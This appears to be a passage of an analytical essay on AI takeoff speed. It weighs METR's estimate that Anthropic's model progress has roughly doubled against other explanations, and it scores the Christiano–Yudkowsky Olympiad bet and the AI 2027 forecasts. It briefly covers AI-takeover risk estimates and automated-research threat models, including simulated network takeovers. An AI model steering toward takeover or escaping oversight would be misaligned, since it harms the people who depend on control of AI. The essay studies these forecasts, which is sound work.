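METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough measurement so far, looks at results to determine whether Anthropic's models were improving faster and whether AI was the cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

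METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the new rate at 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15.

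The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This could be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, so that 1.9 exaggerates the change. It could also be because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison understate Anthropic's progress.

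METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. He adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

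Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on hidden evidence. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, which was tentative. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

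News reports also left out an important qualification. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks and excludes work that needs judgment, at which models are weaker.

Anthropic had private figures close to METR's some months earlier. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in the public version of its August Risk Report that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2. It thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, but that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor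 of 1.97.

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign. The threshold is met when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it may imminently cross the threshold.

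### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which grows through both larger training runs and better software. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the speedup. To double the overall rate of progress, software must improve three times as fast if it supplied half of the old progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

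Software progress depends on research labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, that each can partly replace the other, and that AI has multiplied only the labour. Under these assumptions, doubling software progress takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. If labour replaces computing less easily than Cotra assumes, it takes even more labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up a doubled pace takes more and more labour. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply the increase. Cotra doesn't derive a number for this, but judges that after several months of faster progress the labour uplift may need to be about 10, and says that much more or less is plausible.

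A rough calculation shows how much depends on her assumptions. Suppose, in line with the estimates of *r* close to 1, that software efficiency and research effort both used to double every nine months, and that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last.

| Pace of software progress (old rate = 1) | Labour uplift needed at the start | After six months | After six months, if experiment computing rises by the same factor as labour |
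|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 6.3 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 57 | 7.6 |

Cotra's figure of 10 matches the lowest software pace in her range, kept up for six months. For AI alone to double overall progress, the uplift would need to be 25 or more by then, unless research has better returns than this calculation assumes. The figures in the last column are much lower. An uplift of 3 to 8 could be enough if Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing for experiments than it otherwise would have.

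Cotra defines an uplift of 10 as every researcher working as if they had ten days for each day in the outside world. A company that hired nine more people for each researcher would gain much less, because large teams have to coordinate and can't think any faster. She notes that 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, but such reports have been unreliable, so this is weak support.

Her figure is also hard to reconcile with the share of research that Claude leads. Even if Claude did its 26% of the old workload instantly, people would have to do the remaining 74% at least 7.4 times as fast for the whole workload to go ten times as fast. That is possible if Claude also does most of the work on projects that people lead, but then most of the speedup would come from Claude's assistance rather than from research it leads.

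### Other causes of the faster pace

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive, he argues, has good reason to give them more computing for experiments. He uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying this to METR's 80% reduces AI's share of the acceleration to 44%.

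METR ruled out growth in *training* computation as the main cause, but not growth in computing for experiments. The weak point is the assumption that computing rose in step with labour, since chips are scarce and Anthropic also needs them to serve its customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, AI would get 80% of the credit only if the cost of extra computing rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

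Part of this disagreement is about what to count as AI's effect. If the extra experiments became worth running only because AI could write and manage them, METR could reasonably count them. But the source of the speedup still matters for takeoff. A speedup that relies on moving computing from other uses into research can't keep growing once research has all of Anthropic's computing, while one that comes from better AI researchers might.

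The faster progress could also come from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than from AI speeding up research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* responds to METR's findings by comparing companies on the public version of the index. The doubling of the industry's pace in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, and Anthropic's rate didn't double until late 2025. Each company's rate has doubled only once. Nobody credits OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024, and Anthropic's could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

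This explanation is the most serious challenge to METR's conclusion, because it fits the size of the change and accounts for why the estimate shrinks when METR includes other developers. It also raises the question of why OpenAI, which has strong coding agents of its own, hasn't had a second doubling. METR partly agrees. It thinks other causes contributed to the start of the acceleration, but credits AI with keeping the pace high in 2026. Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI.

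A one-time jump could also account for some of the change. Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of schedule on Anthropic's index. Adding four months of progress to an otherwise ordinary year gives 16 months of progress in 12, or 1.3 times the old rate. This jump can explain the data from public models without any change in the underlying pace. Mowshowitz points out that the internal models in METR's graph rule out a jump alone, and dprkay, who replotted the data, agrees. But dprkay finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well.

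These doubts make AI's contribution much less certain than the headline figure suggests. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace by about 70%. If AI causes Tadepalli's 44% of the increase instead, it has raised the pace by about 40%. If the true pace is 1.4 times the old one, the 44% share implies a rise of about 18%, and if nostalgebraist is right, the effect could be smaller still.

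### What each view would have expected

Someone with Christiano's view should have expected a noticeable speedup by the time AI led about a quarter of research, and most of the evidence suggests there is one. It is larger than some close observers expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

METR's finding is some evidence against the version of the fast-takeoff view in which AI contributes almost nothing to research until it can do nearly all of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real AI-driven speedup at this stage was 70% on the slow-takeoff view and 35% on this version of the fast one. Knowing for certain that the speedup was real would then double the odds of the slow view relative to this fast one. But METR's finding is uncertain. If METR had a 90% chance of reporting much the same result when the speedup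 was real and a 40% chance when it wasn't, the odds would rise by a factor of only about 1.3.

The speedup is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In the reactor model, improvements already lead to further improvements below the threshold. A speedup of 1.4 to 1.7 times, if it had levelled off, would correspond to a gain factor of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, and such a process can still run away later. The speedup is no evidence against Byrnes's view, since he expects the decisive AI to come from elsewhere.

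If full automation comes at the end of 2027, as Todd's extrapolation suggests, the speedup will have started only about two years beforehand. That is too early to fit a sudden threshold, but it leaves little time for the effects on the wider world that Christiano also predicted. Faster research inside one company is evidence that self-improvement starts gradually, but it isn't evidence either way on whether the economy will change before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

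Several measurements could show within a year which explanation is right. If Anthropic sped up because it was late to benefit from reinforcement learning, its index should keep rising by about 29 points a year or slow down as that method matures. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the index should rise even faster. It would help even more if OpenAI and Google let METR repeat the study. Their models are strong enough that AI help should have sped them up too. But if Anthropic was only late to a gain that OpenAI already had, that gain shouldn't appear again at OpenAI.

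Figures on how much computing companies use for experiments would test Tadepalli's argument. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how they divide their computing, how much research AI leads, and how well people oversee it. The published figures would need to show experiments separately to test the argument. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organizations access to its internal data.

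METR has considered improving its trials by making them shorter and better paid, and by assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. An AI company could avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving randomly chosen teams the previous generation of models for a few weeks, then comparing how many useful software improvements each group finds with the same computing budget. Repeating this with each new generation would show whether the uplift from one generation to the next is growing, as Christiano's view implies, or staying small, as it should if the important gains come only at the end.

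## Bets and scored forecasts

Deciding which view METR's finding supports requires guessing what each side would have predicted. Forecasts written down beforehand, with probabilities, reduce this guesswork. Very few such forecasts bear on takeoff, and the best known is about a mathematics contest for school students.

### The Olympiad bet

About 8% of contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad win gold medals. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano first guessed that an AI was well over five years away from winning one. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised at all by a run of theorem-proving successes in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano gave that about a 1% chance. After someone else mentioned that Metaculus users gave a gold medal an 8% chance by 2025, Yudkowsky doubled their figure and said at least 16%. Christiano then raised his 1% to 2% and put the chance by the end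 of 2025 below 4%.

Christiano had been relying on his memories of the Olympiad from 2008. When he looked at recent contests, he found that solving four of the six problems had been enough for gold more often than he thought, so he raised his figure to 8%. He put a separate 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, which by his rule was usually the sixth. He published both numbers in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and invited Yudkowsky to revise his own. Yudkowsky didn't, so Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

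Before the 2025 results came in, Christiano spelled out the terms of the bet on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The developers had to finish their AI before July 15, 2025, and couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems. The AI had the same time limits as the contestants, had to settle on one proof per problem, and got no partial credit. A company could grade its own proofs if the result was defensible, but it couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of an AI having the ability by the end of 2025, which would also allow attempts after the contest. Christiano said he would have given that version a probability of about 10%.

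In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) that Google's model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the time limit. Olympiad coordinators graded its proofs and gave it 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold that year. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had reached only silver, after two to three days of computation. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, whose proofs three former medalists had graded for the company.

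Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Neither model solved problem 6, so Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem proved correct. But this doesn't show that he forecast better than Yudkowsky, who never gave a probability for that problem.

The likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who trusted the two men equally beforehand should now give Yudkowsky about two thirds of their trust. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky therefore had more credibility to gain from the bet than Christiano, although both men thought Yudkowsky would probably lose.

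Even the factor of 2 depends on a few hours of study, before which Christiano's figure was 4% and the ratio would have been 4. He later said that he had overestimated how hard the problems were, as people often do in a field they know, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the topic on which they differed most. One reader thought neither man had studied the question enough to justify a factor of 2 and suggested about 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

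### What the medal implies about takeoff

The ratio compares two forecasters. It doesn't measure evidence about takeoff, because their percentages mostly didn't come from their views of takeoff. Christiano had said in 2021 that a gold medal could come well before AI had a massive economic impact, so an early medal was compatible with his expectations about the economy. Another reader of the bet gave gold a 30% chance on intuition alone. By the same calculation, that reader beat Christiano by a factor of 3.75 and Yudkowsky by a factor of 1.9 without having any theory of takeoff.

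Christiano also wrote in advance that he expected to learn little from a gold medal about whether trends can be extrapolated, because theorem proving hardly had a trend. He also expected to learn little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields or whether investment comes early in valuable ones, because few people had invested in theorem proving and it wasn't worth much money.

He said a gold medal might move him from a 30% chance of a hard takeoff to 50%, a 2.3-fold increase in the odds. He thought an early medal would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on the steady scaling of machine learning. But he said he would update less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

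The winning methods further weaken his reason. OpenAI said its model was a general reasoning system with very little work specific to the Olympiad. Google also started from a general model, though it added extra training, a collection of good solutions and some hints. Both results suggest that general models had improved faster than Christiano expected, and neither looks much like a neglected field suddenly getting the engineering it needed. This faster improvement is mainly evidence about when AI capabilities will arrive.

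Most forecasters predicted dates that were too late. The median forecast for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wider set of predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on world events, were much too slow, and AI experts were somewhat too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months usually took six to 18. So in these years people who expected rapid progress tended to score well, whichever kind of takeoff they believed in.

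### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" scenario, published in April 2025, contains many more checkable predictions than the bet. It describes how AI might develop month by month, with coding fully automated early in 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. This timeline was faster than its authors' median expectations. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of them, explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, although 2027 was still his most likely year. His co-authors expected it later, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

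In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored each quantity by its pace, where 1 means that it changed as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means that it changed half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted that it would reach $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025, but it took until October, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

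| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, though the figure depended on how they combined the results. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. By July, with more data, they thought 75% was closer. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

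Time horizons at an 80% success rate were among the most important measures and among the hardest to grade, because the result depended on the comparison used. They had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the project's original published curve, which contained an error. Naam compared the scenario with work inside AI companies instead of METR's tasks, and calculated that the task lengths it implies are 111 times those that OpenAI reports and 114 times those that Google reports.

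The overall pace doesn't favour either view, because a fast or slow takeoff could run at 65% of the scenario's speed. The order of events is more informative. In February, revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but one critic pointed out that, by the project's own scoring, AI's uplift to software research had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace. Christiano's view implies this order, with large sales coming before much automation of research. The evidence was weak even then, since uplift looked slow mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, and nine months later the order seemed to have reversed.

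### The speedup that the model missed

Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that METR's assessment of Anthropic implies a 1.7-fold speedup in AI progress due to AI. That would be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November.

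If the event happened, the model's 4% forecast was a serious miss. A rival forecaster who had given it 20% would gain a factor of 5 in likelihood over the model. But no such rival is on record, and Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was only 1.15 to 1.3. The size of the miss is also uncertain, because METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that rise, its effect would be about 1.24-fold.

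The AI Futures Project had been revising its forecast dates all year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding earlier by more than a year, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

| When Kokotajlo made the forecast | Milestone | His median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
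| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Full automation of coding | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Full automation of AI research | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 2027 |

His co-authors changed their forecasts more. In August, Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. By November he too thought that AI would probably automate all of AI research, a harder milestone, in 2027.

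Three revisions in the same direction within a year may mean that the authors reacted too little each time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this complaint about forecasters in general. Mowshowitz thinks they should have revised their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their own work was going. He also worries that some forecasters are now overreacting.

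The new dates come from several methods, but they have less support than that implies because nearly all the methods draw on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic's acceleration has another cause, most of the methods will fail together. Lifland and colleagues list several simple extrapolations, most of which give dates in 2027 and one of which gives mid-2028. They also reran their model and kept only the simulated histories that matched a 1.7-fold speedup in November, which gave a median of February 2027 for fully automated AI research. Also requiring the speedup in May to be only 1.2-fold made the date later.

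Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises a different objection, that METR's report shouldn't change the minds of people who expect superintelligence much later. METR measured progress toward automating AI research, and these people often accept that such automation could happen soon. But they think the next step, to AI that beats experts at everything, will need data from outside AI research that is slow to collect, and the report contains no evidence about that step.

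### Where forecasters stood in November 2026

In *Paul Christiano*, a November 16 interview (Patel, 2026), Christiano said he thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. He has in mind systems that could overthrow a government. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies move at full speed. In February 2022, he had given transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040.

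Eleven days later, Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably surpass every human expert before 2029. Patel puts Erdil's probability for this at around 20%, and Erdil gave 10–20% for the runaway software progress it would require. They mainly disagree about whether better AI could keep finding better methods, with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, for long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect that, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040.

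| Forecaster | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence by November 2027, if nobody slows down | about 33% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz | Full automation of AI research in 2027 | somewhat under 50% |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any expert before 2029 | over 50% |
| Erdil | AI better than any expert before 2029 | around 20% |

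These events differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But if Christiano's one-in-three chance per year stayed constant, the total chance would reach nearly 60% by the end of 2028. Christiano, who gave the slow-takeoff view its usual definition, is therefore closer to Kokotajlo than to Erdil on dates.

Kokotajlo and Erdil have given different probabilities for a software explosion before 2029. If it happens, the result will favor Kokotajlo's forecast by a factor of at least 2.5, and if it doesn't, it will favor Erdil's by about 1.6 (taking Kokotajlo's probability as 50%). Their forecasts are better than the Olympiad bet for testing whether software can improve explosively by itself, but the result won't be known until the explosion happens or 2029 arrives.

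### Whether Christiano still predicts a slow takeoff

Christiano's forecast fits part of what he wrote in 2018, when he already expected an intelligence explosion that would start gradually. In the interview, his main short-term worry is that AI development is becoming steadily more automated, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of research labour. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, this is very close to the world Christiano might have described in 2016.

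The economic part of Christiano's view fits badly with superintelligence by November 2027. He expected the world to be going crazy already when incredibly powerful AI arrived, but this superintelligence would arrive after years of nearly ordinary growth. If world output then first doubled within a year during 2028, the takeoff would be fast by his own criterion unless output had grown by about 83% in 2027, enough to complete a doubling over the previous four years. The takeoff could still count as slow if the new AI needed several years to build robots and factories, because output might then double over four years first. But the danger would then have come before the growth, as Kokotajlo argued in 2020 and Christiano doubted at the time.

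In the interview he also says there is "very little chance" of a transition "that looks smooth". He was talking about how disruptive such rapid change would be and why people will probably have to slow it down. His 2018 argument was about whether large effects arrive in stages, so he wasn't retracting it.

He hasn't contradicted himself either. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance in 2018 and later 40–50%, so he always took this kind of outcome seriously. He now gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, which leaves a two-in-three chance that it comes later, when AI would have had more time to change the economy. But if it does arrive within a year, the slow-takeoff view will have been wrong about the economy in the case that matters most for preparation.

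### Writing forecasts that could separate the views

A useful forecast needs a probability from each side. Yudkowsky gave none for the hardest Olympiad problem, so nobody can score him on it, and AI 2027 has no corresponding scenario from people with the opposite view. The two probabilities should also be far apart. If one side says 16% and the other says 8%, it would typically take around 70 independent questions for the results to favour the better forecaster by 10 to 1, compared with four or five questions at 75% and 25%. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he expected it to be very hard to find anything within five years on which he and Christiano differed that much.

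The forecasters also have to settle the measure beforehand, including the data, the test setup and who judges the result. The confusion over "by the end of 2025" didn't affect the bet, because the medals came in July, but the choice of measure completely changed the grade for AI 2027's time horizons. They should state in advance which view each outcome favours and by how much, as Christiano did for the Olympiad.

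Timing is the hardest requirement for a bet to meet. Yudkowsky suggested questions on which Christiano's view seemed to imply more than his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and $10 trillion spent on training one model. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records Christiano's offer of a bet on growth. He gave a 25% chance that automation, rather than something like recovery from a pandemic, would cause four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. This bet is close to the centre of the dispute, but Yudkowsky could hardly win it before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying.

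One way around the problem is to tie a question to a stage of automation instead of a date. People with slow-takeoff views then can't explain a quiet economy by saying powerful AI is further off than they thought. The three questions below use this idea or ask how much warning people get. Their probabilities are invented, and each side would have to supply its own.

| Question | Chance on the slow-takeoff view | Chance on the late-threshold view | If yes | If no |
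|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic first reports that Claude leads half of its AI research, do Anthropic and OpenAI have a combined run rate above $300 billion? | 60% | 30% | 2 to 1 for slow | 1.75 to 1 for fast |
| When an AI first takes over the UK AI Security Institute's next hardest simulated network, had a model released at least six months earlier completed half of the steps? | 70% | 35% | 2 to 1 for slow | 2.2 to 1 for fast |
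| Does American output per hour of work grow by 4% or more in some calendar year before an AI company reports full automation of its AI research? | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 for slow | 1.8 to 1 for fast |

Each question needs conditions. For the first, Anthropic would have to keep the rating method it used in August 2026, when the share was 26%, or let outsiders repeat it. For the second, the institute would have to publish its list of steps in advance and run older models on the same network with the same starting access. The third should exclude recessions and the recoveries after them, since productivity figures can jump when many people lose or regain their jobs.

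Multiplying the three results would overstate the evidence, because high AI revenue and high productivity growth would partly reflect the same thing. None of the questions would test Byrnes's view, which is about a kind of AI that nobody has built. If Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures is right, the first question will be answered by the middle of 2027.
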